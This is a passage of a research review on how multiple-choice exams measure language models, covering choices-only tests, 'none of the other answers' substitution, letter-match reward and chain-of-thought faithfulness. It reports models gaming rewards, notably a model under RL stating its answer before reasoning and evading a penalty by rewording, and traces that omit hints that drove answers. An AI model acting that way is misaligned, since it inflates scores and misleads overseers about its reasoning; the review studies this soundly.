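Medical questions with images can have the same problem. In *MedQA-MM*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared different inputs on six collections of such questions. Averaged over 13 model configurations, accuracy was 62.6% with the image, question and options, 54.0% without the image, and 29.7% with only the options.

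Ukraine's commission for selecting judges published 11,990 four-option exam questions with their answers. Ovcharov (2026), in *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, gave Claude Haiku 4.5 only the answer options for each question, in eight random orders. The model scored 38.3%, compared with 25% expected by chance. It chose the correct answer in all eight orders for 1,419 questions (11.8%), whereas blind guessing would do so for about 0.2 questions on average.

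The options' surface features explain little of this. Always choosing the longest option scores 27.8%, and searching for the options' wording in 280,059 legal texts scores 12.8%. Ovcharov concludes that the model recognises which option reads like real law. For example, one question asks what a child under 14 may do independently. The correct option, "perform minor everyday transactions", uses the language of the Civil Code, while one distractor, "perform various everyday transactions", does not.

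This depends on the options being complete legal statements. In LEXam, another collection of law exams, the four-option questions have options such as "i and iii", which refer to statements in the question. In Ovcharov's choices-only test on LEXam, accuracy was at chance level.

Stronger models can answer more questions correctly from the options alone. Ovcharov removed every question that Haiku had answered correctly in at least five of eight orderings of the options. On the remaining 8,128 questions, Haiku scored 20.4%, below chance, but GPT-5.6 scored 51.5%. A training set can therefore pass a choices-only test with a weak model and still let a stronger model find answers without the question.

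Ovcharov also shows how to keep position bias out of the score. Llama 3.1 8B scored 29.2% without the question, slightly above the 25% expected from chance, but it answered A on 92% of questions and A was the most common correct letter. Ovcharov's correction places the correct option in each of the four positions in turn and averages the four scores. A model that always answers A then scores 100% once and 0% three times, which averages to 25%. Any excess over 25% must come from the options' content. After this correction, GPT-5.6 had an excess of 26.5 points and Gemini 3.1 Pro 24.0, while 14 of the 18 models tested had 3.1 points or less.

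### Does choices-only success show cheating?

The case that it does has four premises:

1. The model beats chance when it sees only the options.
2. It does so by using cues in the options.
3. Those cues have nothing to do with the knowledge the question tests.
4. The model relies on the same cues when it also sees the question.

If all four are true, the model's exam score overstates its knowledge, and training that rewards the score will reinforce the cues.

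It is well established that models given only the options beat chance after controlling for position bias. The most likely explanation is that they use cues in the options, but they may instead have memorised the exam. *Artifacts or Abduction* found little sign of exact memorisation, and Ovcharov found no evidence that the leaking models had memorised the Ukrainian questions. Neither study can rule out memorisation for every model and dataset.

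The cues in the options are often relevant to the subject. Recognising a real legal rule takes legal knowledge, and reconstructing a question about renewable resources takes some science. But recognising a true statement doesn't show that a model can apply the rule to a case, which is usually what an exam is meant to test.

The main question is whether models rely on the cues when they also have the question, and the evidence is mixed. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, tested this in language inference. They took examples that simple models could get right through cues, kept the hypothesis and rewrote the premise so that the right label changed. One hypothesis was "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert". The original premise put her in a green field, and the edited one put her in the Sahara, which changed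 the label from contradiction to implied. On 600 such examples, a model trained on the full input, cues included, was right about three-quarters of the time or more in seven of the eight kinds of edit, but only 42% of the time when the label changed from neutral to implied. So it had mostly learned to use the premise, even though the cues alone would have earned good scores in training.

Balepur and Rudinger (2024), in *Is Your Large Language Model Knowledgeable or a Choices-Only Cheater?*, built a similar test for multiple-choice questions. Their contrast set has 820 questions in pairs. The two questions in a pair have the same two options, such as "the sun" and "the rain", but different correct answers. A model that ignores the question and picks the same option both times gets one right, so it scores 50%.

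Balepur and Rudinger ran 12 open models on the contrast set and on the ordinary questions it came from, and ranked the models on each. The two rankings agreed closely, with a Kendall's τ (1 for identical rankings, about 0 for unrelated ones) of 0.88 when the prompt contained five solved examples and 0.91 with ten. The researchers conclude that choices-only shortcuts don't explain any model's rank.

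The result only compares rankings, so it is weaker than it sounds. If all 12 models relied on shortcuts to the same degree, their scores would fall together and their order would stay the same. The result does rule out one model ranking higher because it used shortcuts much more than the others. The models also had not been trained to reason with reinforcement learning, and the questions covered only common sense and school science.

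Evidence on the other side comes from Wang, Zhang and colleagues, who took 306 medical image questions where the correct option was noticeably longer or more specific than the rest and rewrote the options to remove the difference. They kept the image, the question and the correct answer. Accuracy fell by 6.6 points. Models chose the rewritten distractors 9.5 points more often and the untouched ones 2.9 points less often. The models were therefore using the length or specificity of the options even when they could see the whole question, unless the rewriting also made those distractors more medically plausible.

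The effect on a whole exam is probably small. The 306 questions are 4% of the 7,706 that Wang, Zhang and colleagues audited, so a 6.6-point fall on them would lower the total score by about 0.3 points. Other questions may have the same cue but no safe way to remove it, and removing two other kinds of cue lowered accuracy by 3.5 and 4.8 points on about 100 questions each. On current evidence, models use cues in the options alongside the question, but the cues don't account for most of their scores.

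### What training does to the shortcut

As with guessing, training favours a shortcut on questions where it is right more often than reasoning. On an exam like PersianMedQA, answering from the options alone would earn an average reward of about 0.36, so the risk is mainly on questions where the model's reasoning succeeds less often than that.

In a small experiment, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger trained Qwen2.5 3B either with supervised fine-tuning to output the correct answer directly, or with GRPO, which rewarded reasoning traces that ended in the correct answer. Given only the options, both versions beat chance on all three benchmarks, and GRPO did little better than supervised fine-tuning. GRPO's advantage was larger when the question was included.

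This is mildly reassuring, since reinforcement learning seems to have improved the use of the question more than the use of cues. But the experiment was preliminary and used one small model. It compared only the two training methods, so it does not show how much GRPO changed choices-only accuracy relative to the untrained model. It is also unclear from the description whether the models behind the choices-only scores were trained with the questions or on the options alone.

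It appears to be the only published reinforcement learning run with a choices-only test. No such test seems to exist for runs on medical or legal exam questions, including the medical experiments with rewritten distractors.

### A control for a training run

A choices-only control would take little compute, because most of it needs only extra answers from models that developers have already trained. Suppose a team trains a model on medical exam questions with letter-match reward and holds back 2,000 four-option questions for testing. The control has four steps.

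1. **Test before training.** The untrained model answers the held-out questions normally, and then from the options alone in eight orders, with the correct option in each position twice. It should reason before answering, as it will in training. The prompt should tell it to choose an option by any means, because some models decline to answer when the question is missing and so appear less able to use the cues than they are.
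2. **Repeat after training.** The trained model takes exactly the same tests.
3. **Split the questions.** A question counts as leaky if either model answers it correctly from the options in at least five of the eight orders. A blind guesser would do this less than 3% of the time. Using both models matters because, as Ovcharov found, questions that are safe from one model may not be safe from a better one.
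4. **Compare the gains.** If the model has learned more medicine, its accuracy with the question should also rise on the questions that don't leak.

The example below uses invented numbers to show why ordinary accuracy is not enough. Two training runs start from the same model and finish with the same accuracy. For simplicity, the options give away the answers to the same 500 questions in both runs.

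| Accuracy on held-out questions (invented) | Before training | After run 1 | After run 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 2,000, with the question | 60% | 66% | 66% |
| All 2,000, options only | 36% | 37% | 44% |
| 500 leaky questions, with the question | 80% | 84% | 96% |
| 1,500 other questions, with the question | 53% | 60% | 56% |

Run 1 improved mostly on questions whose options don't give away the answer, and its choices-only accuracy barely changed. Run 2 improved mostly on questions whose options do, and its choices-only accuracy rose by eight points, about five times the sampling error. Run 2's gain of under three points on the other questions could be noise, since the sampling error of that comparison is up to 1.8 points.

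Subtracting choices-only accuracy from ordinary accuracy would be a poor substitute for the split, because a model may be able to answer a question correctly from the options alone and also know how to solve it. Subtraction would count that knowledge as a shortcut.

Choices-only accuracy can also rise because a model has learned more about the subject, so a rise alone doesn't prove that a run was bad, and interpreting it takes more information. For example, a model that learns more pharmacology will also get better at guessing that a list containing nitrofurantoin belongs to a question about a bladder infection.

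One control is another training run on the same questions with their text removed, which shows how much reinforcement learning can extract from the options alone. *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (2026) cites work by Chandak and colleagues in which models trained only on sets of answers clearly beat chance, so this run would probably learn something. If it reached 45% from the options and run 1 stayed at 37%, ordinary training left most of the available cues unused. Another version of this control keeps the text but pairs each set of options with the wrong question. *A System 1 Decision Model for Medical Multiple-Choice Questions* (2026) includes this shuffled-question control, though for a small scoring model without reinforcement learning.

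The other addition is a medical contrast set. A doctor could write a second question for the pregnant patient's six options, about a young man with confirmed chlamydia, so that the answer becomes doxycycline. A model that has learned to pick nitrofurantoin whenever it sees this list would get the first question right and the second wrong. In law, the same method would work best on options that are complete statements of law, because options such as "i and iii" have no content for a model to recognise. In science, a team could keep the same numerical options and change a quantity in the question so that a different option becomes correct.

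## Replacing the right answer with "none of the other answers"

NOTA substitution replaces the correct option with "none of the other answers", which becomes the correct choice. The question and the other options stay the same, whereas a choices-only test removes the question and keeps the options.

In the question about the pregnant patient with a bladder infection, "none of the other answers" would replace nitrofurantoin. The original option F, "none of the above", would have to be removed because it would mean the same thing. The remaining drugs are ampicillin, ceftriaxone, ciprofloxacin and doxycycline. A model that works out that the patient needs nitrofurantoin should choose the new option because the drug is no longer listed, but a model that has only learned to associate this kind of patient with the word "nitrofurantoin" may pick one of the other drugs.

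*Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Bedi, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) bases its test on the argument that a model that reasons should keep its accuracy after the substitution, because the clinical problem has not changed. A fall in accuracy would suggest that the model relied on patterns.

### How far accuracy falls

Bedi's team drew 100 questions from MedQA, replaced the right answer in each with "none of the other answers" and had a clinician check every altered question. They kept the 68 for which the new option was correct. Six models then answered both versions of these questions, reasoning step by step. The table shows their accuracy in per cent.

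| Model | Original | After substitution | Drop in points | Questions lost (of 68) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 92.7 | 83.8 | 8.8 | 6 |
| o3-mini | 95.6 | 79.4 | 16.2 | 11 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88.2 | 61.8 | 26.5 | 18 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 92.7 | 58.8 | 33.8 | 23 |
| GPT-4o | 85.3 | 48.5 | 36.8 | 25 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 80.9 | 42.6 | 38.2 | 26 |

These figures come from the article's table, as its text assigns the drops of Claude, Gemini and GPT-4o to the wrong models. The printed confidence intervals are also doubtful, because every bound is a multiple of 1/74, as if the test had 74 questions. Still, four models answered 18 to 26 fewer questions correctly, a far larger drop than chance would produce. DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, the two models trained to reason at length, had much smaller drops. DeepSeek-R1's drop of six questions is barely statistically significant.

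Sánchez Salido, Gonzalo and Marco (2025) proposed the technique in *None of the Others* as a test of memorisation for any subject. They applied it to 13,346 MMLU questions and 950 questions from a private Spanish university entrance exam, each in English and Spanish. On the English MMLU questions, o3-mini's score fell from 89% to 65%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from 86% to 40% and GPT-3.5 Turbo's from 66% to 9%. Across 16 models, scores fell by an average of 57% on MMLU and 50% on the private exam. These drops are percentages of the original score, so they look larger than Bedi's, which are in percentage points.

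A relative drop can also make a weak model look better than it is. Llama 2 7B had the third-smallest drop on English MMLU, but only because its accuracy started at 40% and fell to 29%, close to chance.

Sánchez Salido's team attribute the larger drop on MMLU to memorisation, since a public exam is more likely to have appeared in training data. They also expected larger drops in each exam's original language than in translation. The average drop was instead slightly larger in translation on both exams (for MMLU, 58.4% in Spanish and 56.9% in English), so the evidence for memorisation is weak. Their prompt asked for the letter alone, which left most models no room to check the options one by one.

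Prompting for reasoning helps at least some models. *A recent evaluation on the performance of LLMs on radiation oncology physics* (Wang, Holmes and colleagues, 2025) tested five models from 2024 on 100 questions that a medical physicist had written in the style of a specialist board exam. All five scored above 80% on the original questions, and their scores fell steeply after the substitution. Three of them recovered part of the loss when the prompt told them to explain their reasoning first and then solve the problem in steps. On the 17 questions that need calculation, Gemini 1.5 Pro rose from 24% to 68%. The other two models, o1-preview and GPT-4o, changed by only about one point.

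### Results on newer models

These models all date from early 2025 or before. No published study appears to have tested the strongest models of 2026 on Bedi's 68 checked questions, but newer models still show large drops in accuracy on similar tests.

Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *CLEAR*, tested 17 models, including GPT-5.2, on MedQA, MedMCQA and difficult published cases from the *Journal of the American Medical Association* (JAMA). They replaced the correct answer with "None of the Above" and told the models to choose it after ruling out the other options. Every model did worse than on the original questions. On the JAMA cases, GPT-5.2 chose "None of the Above" about half the time and GPT-4o about 30% of the time. Blind guessing among four options would give 25%. Asking models to write out their reasoning raised the average rate by 2.4 to 8.5 points, depending on the dataset.

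*Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) tests this on legal questions. Each question is a passage from a US court opinion that cites an earlier case, and the model must identify what the earlier case decided (its holding). Demir added a sixth option saying that none of the listed holdings was right. In 1,670 of the 5,314 questions, a similar holding from another case replaced the correct one, so the sixth option was the right answer. On these, Gemini 3.8 Flash still picked a holding 38% of the time, GPT-6 Luna 67% and Claude Haiku 5.5 81%. Demir ran these small, cheap models at their lowest reasoning setting above none, so stronger models that reason at length might do better.

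Some 2026 systems return a probability for each option instead of writing text. *How Reliable Are System-One Decisions in Medicine?* (2026) compares them with language models on 15 medical datasets and finds that most of the models it tests have trouble recognising when the correct answer is missing.

Another medical audit selects its questions in a way that exaggerates the drop. *Addressing benchmarking gaps in large language models for health and medicine* describes a procedure that alters only the MedQA questions a model has just answered correctly, so the model's accuracy starts at 100% and can only fall. Some of those correct answers were lucky guesses, and the model would miss some of them if it answered the same unaltered questions again. The procedure also tells the model that more than one option may be correct, so the substitution is not the only change.

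### Questions that still have an answer

A drop in accuracy shows pattern matching only if the altered question has one clear answer. The best evidence on how often it does is Bedi's review, in which clinicians rejected 32 of the 100 altered questions. The article does not explain each rejection, but the question about the pregnant patient, which asks for the best treatment, shows how one can happen. With nitrofurantoin gone, ampicillin is a reasonable second choice because doctors consider it safe in pregnancy, although many of the bacteria that cause bladder infections resist it. A model might know that nitrofurantoin is the right drug and still choose ampicillin as the best option listed, and some examiners would agree with that choice.

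The MedQA rejection rate comes from 100 questions, so its sampling error is nearly five percentage points and the true rate is plausibly between a quarter and two-fifths. Studies that make the substitution automatically probably include many questions that a clinician would reject. *CLEAR* describes no clinician check of its altered questions, and its JAMA cases are about what the doctor should do next, which often has more than one defensible answer. GPT-5.2's 50% therefore reflects both real errors and reasonable second choices.

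Tam, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *None of the Above, Less of the Right*, tried to remove MMLU questions that were unsuitable for this replacement. One example asks what an unborn animal is called once it has the basic structure of its kind. If the correct answer, "a fetus", is removed, "an embryo", the stage just before, looks like the closest answer. They also excluded questions whose options form a sequence, such as needle sizes. GPT-4o applied these rules and judged about 73% of science and mathematics questions suitable, compared with 50% in the social sciences. The filter is rough, since GPT-4o agreed with human labels on only 72% of a sample of 200 questions.

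Even after this filtering, average accuracy across 28 models that reasoned step by step fell from 73.8% to 35.0%. It fell much less in mathematics than in subjects such as business ethics. In mathematics, a model can calculate the answer and find that it is missing, but in business ethics it has to judge which option is best, and one of the remaining options is nearly always better than the others.

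Demir's wording deals with this objection more directly. The sixth option states that none of the listed holdings is the one the case is cited for, which is a matter of fact, not of degree. Models still picked a wrong holding in most of these questions, so the "best remaining option" explanation can't account for all their errors. However, nobody checked whether the replacement holdings also fitted the passage.

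### A phrase that is usually wrong

A model may also have learned that "none of the above" is rarely the correct answer. Sánchez Salido's team suggest this because several models scored well below chance after the substitution. A model guessing blindly would choose the phrase about a quarter of the time, so GPT-3.5 Turbo's score of 9% means that it avoided the phrase.

Changing the option's wording also changes the result, even when the meaning stays the same. In Tam's tests, Llama 8B correctly chose the option 32% of the time when it was worded "None of the above" and 13% when it was worded "Answer not found". In *CLEAR*, GPT-5.2 chose "None of the Above" in just over half of the JAMA cases, "I don't know" in 25% and "I need assistance" in 20%. These three options differ in meaning, but in each case the model only had to avoid endorsing a wrong answer.

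Avoiding the phrase can be sensible even for a model that reasons well. Suppose that the phrase appears on a six-option question and is correct 2% of the time. When the right answer is missing, the model's reasoning arrives at an answer that is not on the list 80% of the time. When the right answer is on the list, the model still arrives at an unlisted answer 10% of the time, by mistake. (All three numbers are invented.) If the model's answer is not on the list, the probability that the phrase is correct is

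(0.02 × 0.8) / (0.02 × 0.8 + 0.98 × 0.1) ≈ 0.14

The five other options share the remaining probability of 0.86, or about 0.17 each, so even a random choice among them is more likely to be right than the phrase. The model does best to assume that it has made a mistake and choose one of them, which a NOTA test would count as a failure to reason. If the phrase were correct one time in six, its probability of being right here would rise to 0.62 and the model should choose it.

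A large drop shows that a model's score depends on the answer being on the list. This could have several causes, so the drop does not show that the model cannot work out the answer. Having the model first answer the question without options would help to separate these causes. If it answers nitrofurantoin and then chooses ampicillin from the altered list, it could produce the right answer without options, and the list changed its choice.

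### Choosing the phrase for the wrong reason

A high score after the substitution is not proof of reasoning either. In the tests by Bedi's team, Sánchez Salido's team, and Wang, Holmes and colleagues, the substituted phrase is correct in every altered question, so a model that always chose it would score 100%.

Demir's mixed design shows that such a score can be misleading. Before any extra training, the open model Qwen3-8B correctly rejected all the listed holdings in 78% of the questions where the right one was missing, compared with 62% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. But it also rejected them all in 58% of the questions where the right one was present. Supervised training on 10,000 questions with correct answers cut this second error to 7% and raised overall accuracy from 44% to 75%. The model's score on the questions with a missing answer fell to 62%, so a test using only those questions would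 make it look worse after training, even though it was more accurate overall.

A model can also reject every option without identifying what is wrong with the question. In *RealFin*, Dai, Lin and colleagues (2026) removed an essential fact from finance exam questions and replaced the originally correct option with "None of the above". They scored the choice and the explanation separately, and counted an explanation as correct only if it identified the missing fact. On the English questions, GPT-OSS-120B chose "None of the above" 89.1% of the time but explained it correctly only 20.7% of the time. Among the models that did well, Fin-R1-7B, a smaller model trained for finance, had the narrowest gap, with 84.5% for choices and 42.5% for explanations.

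### How people do on the same kind of question

People also score lower when "none of the above" is correct. Tam's team cite an experiment by DiBattista, Sinnige-Egger and Fortuna (2014) in which students' average score fell from 61.4% to 41.8%. That drop of about 20 points is larger than those of DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini in Bedi's test and smaller than those of the other four models, though the comparison is rough because the questions and test-takers were different. Few people would conclude from the students' results that they had been matching patterns instead of reasoning.

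Tam's team also cites research pointing to a similar habit in eyewitnesses, who often pick someone from a line-up even when the right response is to pick no one. Education researchers have found the opposite problem, in which a student can earn the mark for "none of the above" by rejecting the listed options without knowing the correct answer.

Bedi's team did not test people. Wang, Holmes and colleagues had results from nine medical physicists and trainees on the original exam but chose not to give people the altered one, because test-takers would soon notice that the answer was always "None of the above". The models processed each question separately, so they couldn't use the pattern. A fair comparison would need a mixture of altered and unaltered questions.

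Older research also shows that such questions can still be useful in an exam. In a 1990 study by Rich and Johanson, the reliability of the test (how consistently its questions rank the same people, with a maximum of 1) was 0.87 for questions with the option and 0.83 for those without it. Tam's team found values of at least 0.93 for models in every subject group. Making the phrase the correct answer therefore lowers scores without making the ranking much less consistent, although it does change the models' order somewhat.

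### What a letter-match reward would teach

Training on exam questions can affect how a model treats "None of the above". Zhang and colleagues trained on the original version of MedQA and describe its options as including the phrase. It is a wrong answer in their main example, the question about the pregnant patient, and is not an option in the five other questions they print, which have five options each. They do not report how often the phrase appears in the training set or how often it is correct. No other published count seems to exist, although anyone could make one from the public dataset in minutes.

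The count matters because the reward would follow it. Suppose again that the phrase is correct on 2% of the six-option questions that include it. On questions the model can't solve, choosing the phrase earns 0.02 on average, while each other option earns about 0.20. For groups of eight samples and a model that picks every option equally often, the Dr. GRPO formula for a feature of the output gives a push against the phrase of

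0.875 × (1/6) × (5/6) × (0.02 − 0.196) ≈ −0.021

on its log-odds per question. This is about twice as strong as the push towards C in the earlier example, where C was correct 30% of the time. Shuffling the options would not help, because the cue is the phrase itself and not its position. The model would learn that the phrase is nearly always wrong, and would then do badly on a NOTA test even if its medicine had improved.

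No published reinforcement learning run with letter-match reward appears to have made the phrase correct in a fixed share of its questions. The nearest experiment, Tam's, instead used supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimization (DPO). The team took MMLU training questions in three versions: the original, one with the phrase as the correct answer and one with the phrase as a distractor. Llama 3 8B answered each version eight times, and the team kept only questions that the model had answered both correctly and incorrectly. Supervised fine-tuning used one correct response. DPO used pairs of a correct and an incorrect response and made the correct one more probable relative to the incorrect one. The control model trained only on questions without the phrase. GPQA was not in the training data. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

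| Test questions | Control | Supervised | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, original | 63.2 | 62.5 | 63.6 |
| MMLU, phrase correct | 28.5 | 49.5 | 57.7 |
| MMLU, phrase wrong | 64.1 | 55.0 | 54.7 |
| GPQA, original | 31.3 | 32.3 | 29.8 |
| GPQA, phrase correct | 18.2 | 24.2 | 38.9 |
| GPQA, phrase wrong | 39.0 | 34.9 | 30.0 |

Both methods greatly raised accuracy when "none of the other answers" was correct, but lowered it when the phrase was wrong. The control model had avoided the phrase, so it lost many marks when the phrase was correct but had only three options to consider when it wasn't. Training removed much of this habit. The phrase is correct half of the time in the tests, so a model can raise its average by choosing it more often, without getting better at checking the options. Accuracy on the original questions hardly changed.

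Letter-match reward would probably have a similar effect, since it also separates right answers from wrong ones by their final letter. If every question has n options and includes "none of the other answers", the phrase should be correct in 1/n of them. Choosing it blindly then earns exactly chance, so the reward favours neither choosing nor avoiding it. If the phrase is correct in half of the questions, always choosing it earns 0.5 on questions the model can't solve, and training would teach the model to give up on hard questions.

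Automatic substitution would also introduce faulty questions. If a developer altered one question in six and a third of those no longer had a clear answer, as in Bedi's review, about 5% of the training set would have a doubtful answer key. A model that chose ampicillin for good reasons on such a question would earn 0.

The phrase also creates a new kind of spurious reward. A model that mistook the pregnant patient's bladder infection for a yeast infection would look for an antifungal drug, fail to find one and choose "none of the other answers". It would earn the same reward as a model that had looked for nitrofurantoin. The developer still has the text of the deleted option, so they could require the model to name its own answer before choosing a letter, and base the reward on whether the two match. Unlike grading by letter, this check would need to recognise synonyms.

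## Whether the written reasoning shows real problem solving

Requiring a model to state its own answer before it picks a letter would catch some spurious rewards, but the rest of the reasoning trace could still be wrong or mostly unrelated to how the model chose. It helps to check separately whether the steps are correct, whether the trace mentions what led to the answer, and whether the answer depends on the trace.

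Written reasoning can be correct, give the real reason for the answer, or help the model choose it, without doing all three. In the question about the pregnant patient with a bladder infection, a model that diagnoses a kidney infection and then names nitrofurantoin has written incorrect steps. If a model picks nitrofurantoin because it looks like the odd one out and then writes a textbook account of bladder infections, the steps are correct but leave out the real reason. If a model opens with "the answer is E" and then explains, the explanation may be correct and give the real reason, but the model cannot have used it to choose E.

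### Are the steps correct?

A person who knows the subject can test directly whether a trace shows real problem solving by reading it. Song, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) did this for five models from 2024 in *Is Large Language Model Performance on Reasoning Tasks Impacted by Different Ways*. They put 300 school mathematics problems and 300 questions about short stories into several formats, and trained students checked every step of the answers.

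In one format, the last of five options was "Something else", and it was always correct. GPT-4o chose it on 83.7% of the story questions, but its reasoning was right on only 41.8%, so it chose the right option after wrong reasoning on at least 41.9% of the questions. The opposite error was also common. GPT-3.5 reasoned correctly on 80.0% of the mathematics problems in this format but chose the right option on only 16.7%. Models often picked the number closest to their own result instead of "Something else".

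Song's team describe three ways wrong reasoning led to a correct answer. Sometimes the model guessed, in some cases before writing any reasoning. Sometimes it made a small mistake and picked the nearest number, which was correct. Sometimes it chose "Something else" because its faulty calculation matched none of the options. On true-or-false versions of the mathematics problems, Gemma 7B was right 98% of the time when the correct answer was "true" and 10% of the time when it was "false", so it mostly answered "true".

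Selection accuracy and reasoning accuracy were much closer when one of the listed numbers was correct. On the mathematics problems, the two scores were within seven points of each other for four of the five models. The fifth, a model with 1 billion parameters, reasoned correctly far more often than it chose the correct option.

Reading traces by hand is slow, so most studies use another model as the judge, and judges can disagree. Tarek and Beheshti (2025), in *Reward Hacking Mitigation using Verifiable Composite Rewards*, had GPT-4o and MedGemma 4B, a small medical model, score answers to 50 MedQA questions. The two judges' scores for reasoning quality were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.06 for one trained model and −0.11 for another. For answer accuracy, the correlations were 0.31 and 0.62. Stronger judges would probably agree more, but a process accuracy figure from a single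 unchecked judge deserves caution.

### Does the trace mention what led to the answer?

Researchers can't see a model's real reasons for an answer, so they supply one by adding a cue to the question, such as a hint that B is correct. They then look for cases where the model switches to B. If the written reasoning doesn't mention the hint, they count that reasoning as unfaithful.

*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of hints on 100 MedQA questions. When the hint named a wrong option, ChatGPT-5 chose that option 74% of the time, Claude 4.1 Opus 80% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 85%. ChatGPT-5 and Gemini almost never mentioned the hint, while Claude mentioned it in about half of these cases. The paper also tested a position cue by always putting the correct answer at B in the solved examples. The models wrongly chose B only 1% to 2% of the time, so there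 was almost no influence for them to disclose.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) disputes the scoring rule, arguing that a trace that doesn't mention the hint is incomplete but can still be faithful. For example, a hint might make a model look harder at option B, and the trace might then accurately give the medical considerations that decided the answer.

A hint in the prompt is also an imperfect substitute for the cues in an exam. It comes from the user, so following it may be reasonable. Cues in real options, such as one drug that doesn't fit with the others, are subtler, and a model that mentions an explicit hint might not mention them. The test therefore shows that traces can omit something that determined the answer, but it doesn't show how often this happens on unaltered questions.

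### Does the answer depend on the trace?

The usual test is to cut the reasoning trace short and have the model answer from what remains. If the answer stays the same, the model apparently did not need the missing part. In *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026) kept the first 25%, 50% or 75% of the steps in traces on medical questions. Nine of 11 open models gave the same answer after at least one of these cuts on 64% to 93% of questions. The study reports 0% for the other two. For at least one of them, this looks like a measurement fault, because that model's answers hardly changed under the full set of edits.

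This definition of early commitment is generous, because a trace that did real work may have reached its conclusion by the three-quarter mark, and the model still sees the question after the cut, so it can work out the answer again. Reaching an answer before the end isn't unusual on hard problems either. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) tracked the answer that models were heading towards on competition mathematics, graduate science and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions. Between 32% and 67% of the reasoning tokens came after the last change of answer. Some of that text may be padding, but some may be the kind of checking a careful person would do.

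Afolabi's team blanked out one reasoning step at a time and had the model answer again. Only about 10% of the removals changed the answer. They also conclude that removing steps helped more often than it hurt, but this is based on very few questions. ChatGPT-5 initially answered 92 of the 100 questions correctly, so the rate at which removals corrected its wrong answers is based on only eight questions. Overall accuracy fell by one to five points.

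Xu's team also edited the questions by changing a patient's age or sex, negating a finding, or swapping a word such as "acute" for "chronic". On average, in 72.9% of cases the trace did not mention the new word and the answer did not change. In a question about which drug prevents acute mountain sickness, they changed "acute" to "chronic", but Llama 3.1 8B still wrote about acute mountain sickness and chose acetazolamide again.

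An unchanged answer proves little here, because two clinicians reviewed 197 edited questions and judged the original answer still defensible in 98.5% of them. It is more informative that the trace ignored the edit, though even that could be reasonable when the patient's age doesn't matter. A better test would change a fact that alters the answer, as a contrast set does. If the pregnant patient had a fever and tenderness over the kidneys, she would probably have a kidney infection, and ceftriaxone would become the best option. A model that still answered nitrofurantoin would not be using those findings.

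A reasoning trace can be less likely to be correct when the answer depends on it more. Schumann and Riezler took several traces that ended in the same answer and chose the one in which the model became confident in that answer latest, a common measure of how much the answer depends on the trace. In all six comparisons, the chosen traces were correct less often than randomly chosen ones. With Llama 3 8B on algebra problems, for example, 71.0% were correct, compared with 81.5% of random ones. This may be because a model that understands a problem can become confident in the answer early and then explain it well.

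### How a model learned to answer first

Zhang's MED-RLVR experiment, published in February 2025, is the best-known case of reinforcement learning changing the form of a model's written medical reasoning. Zhang and colleagues started from Qwen2.5-3B, a base model with 3 billion parameters and no instruction tuning. They trained it for ten passes through the 10,178 MedQA training questions, without examples of medical reasoning. The prompt asked for reasoning in a marked thinking section, followed by a letter in an answer section. The reward was −1 if the output lacked this layout, 0 if the letter was wrong and 1 if it was right.

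For comparison, a copy of the model learned from the same questions by supervised fine-tuning. The two did about equally well on the MedQA test questions. On 818 health questions from MMLU-Pro, which neither had trained on, the reinforcement learning model scored about 8 points higher, roughly three times the sampling error. Zhang's team suggest that the fine-tuned model had relied on shortcuts that did not transfer. However, that model had learned to output only a letter, so the gain could come from the training method or from writing something before answering.

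The traces went through six stages during training:

1. The model ignored the required layout and wrote short, unstructured replies.
2. It followed the layout but became wordy, going through the options one by one.
3. It kept the layout and reasoned more concisely.
4. It gave the answer at the start of the thinking section, and the section became much shorter. For a man with itchy, watery eyes, the entire reasoning was one sentence naming ketotifen eye drops as the most appropriate treatment. In other cases the model stated the letter first and explained it afterwards.
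5. It wrote step-by-step reasoning before the thinking section and put little more than the answer inside it.
6. It moved the reasoning back into the thinking section and kept it brief, but still answered first on some questions.

Zhang's team call the fourth and fifth stages reward hacking, but the fifth seems much less worrying because the model was reasoning at greater length, though in the wrong place. In the fourth stage, it had stopped giving reasons that could have influenced its choice.

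The reward doesn't explicitly favour answering first, but training makes short traces more common when they end in the right letter more often than longer ones. The fourth stage therefore suggests that, at that point in training, the small model's worked reasoning was no more reliable than its immediate answer. Length may also have mattered directly, because the version of PPO that Zhang's team used deducts a small amount at each token for drifting from the starting model, and these deductions tend to add up over a long answer.

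Zhang's team penalized the model for revealing the answer early, but it found other ways to do so. The same pattern appeared in Qwen2.5-7B. Penalizing wrong answers instead of scoring them 0 slightly lowered accuracy and made the model reveal the answer early more often. The team suspects that a larger model, or one first trained on long worked examples, would be less prone to this. They also saw none of the self-checking reported in mathematics, and the reasoning traces were much shorter.

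Tarek and Beheshti later tried a more elaborate penalty on Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen2.5 3B, using 1,000 MedQA questions. They used a small language model to compare each thinking section with phrases such as "the correct answer is", and the penalty grew with the similarity. They also applied a fixed penalty when the model being trained wrote too much before the thinking section.

On 200 MedQA test questions, the penalties cut the violation rate from 23% to 5% for Qwen and from 11% to 6% for Llama, while Llama's accuracy stayed about the same. On the health questions of MMLU-Pro, Llama's violation rate rose from 32% to 36% and its accuracy fell from 20% to 15%. Qwen's scores varied so much that its apparent gain in accuracy on MedQA, from 34% to 40%, is weak evidence of improvement.

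Their breakdown of the violations is more informative. Without the penalties, 13% of answers in one test broke the layout rule and at most 1% triggered the answer-first detector, so nearly all the improvement there was in layout. The same detector sets the penalty and measures the result, so a model that learned to reveal its answer in different wording, as Zhang's did, would avoid the penalty and not be counted as a violation.

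### Correct letters from flawed medical reasoning

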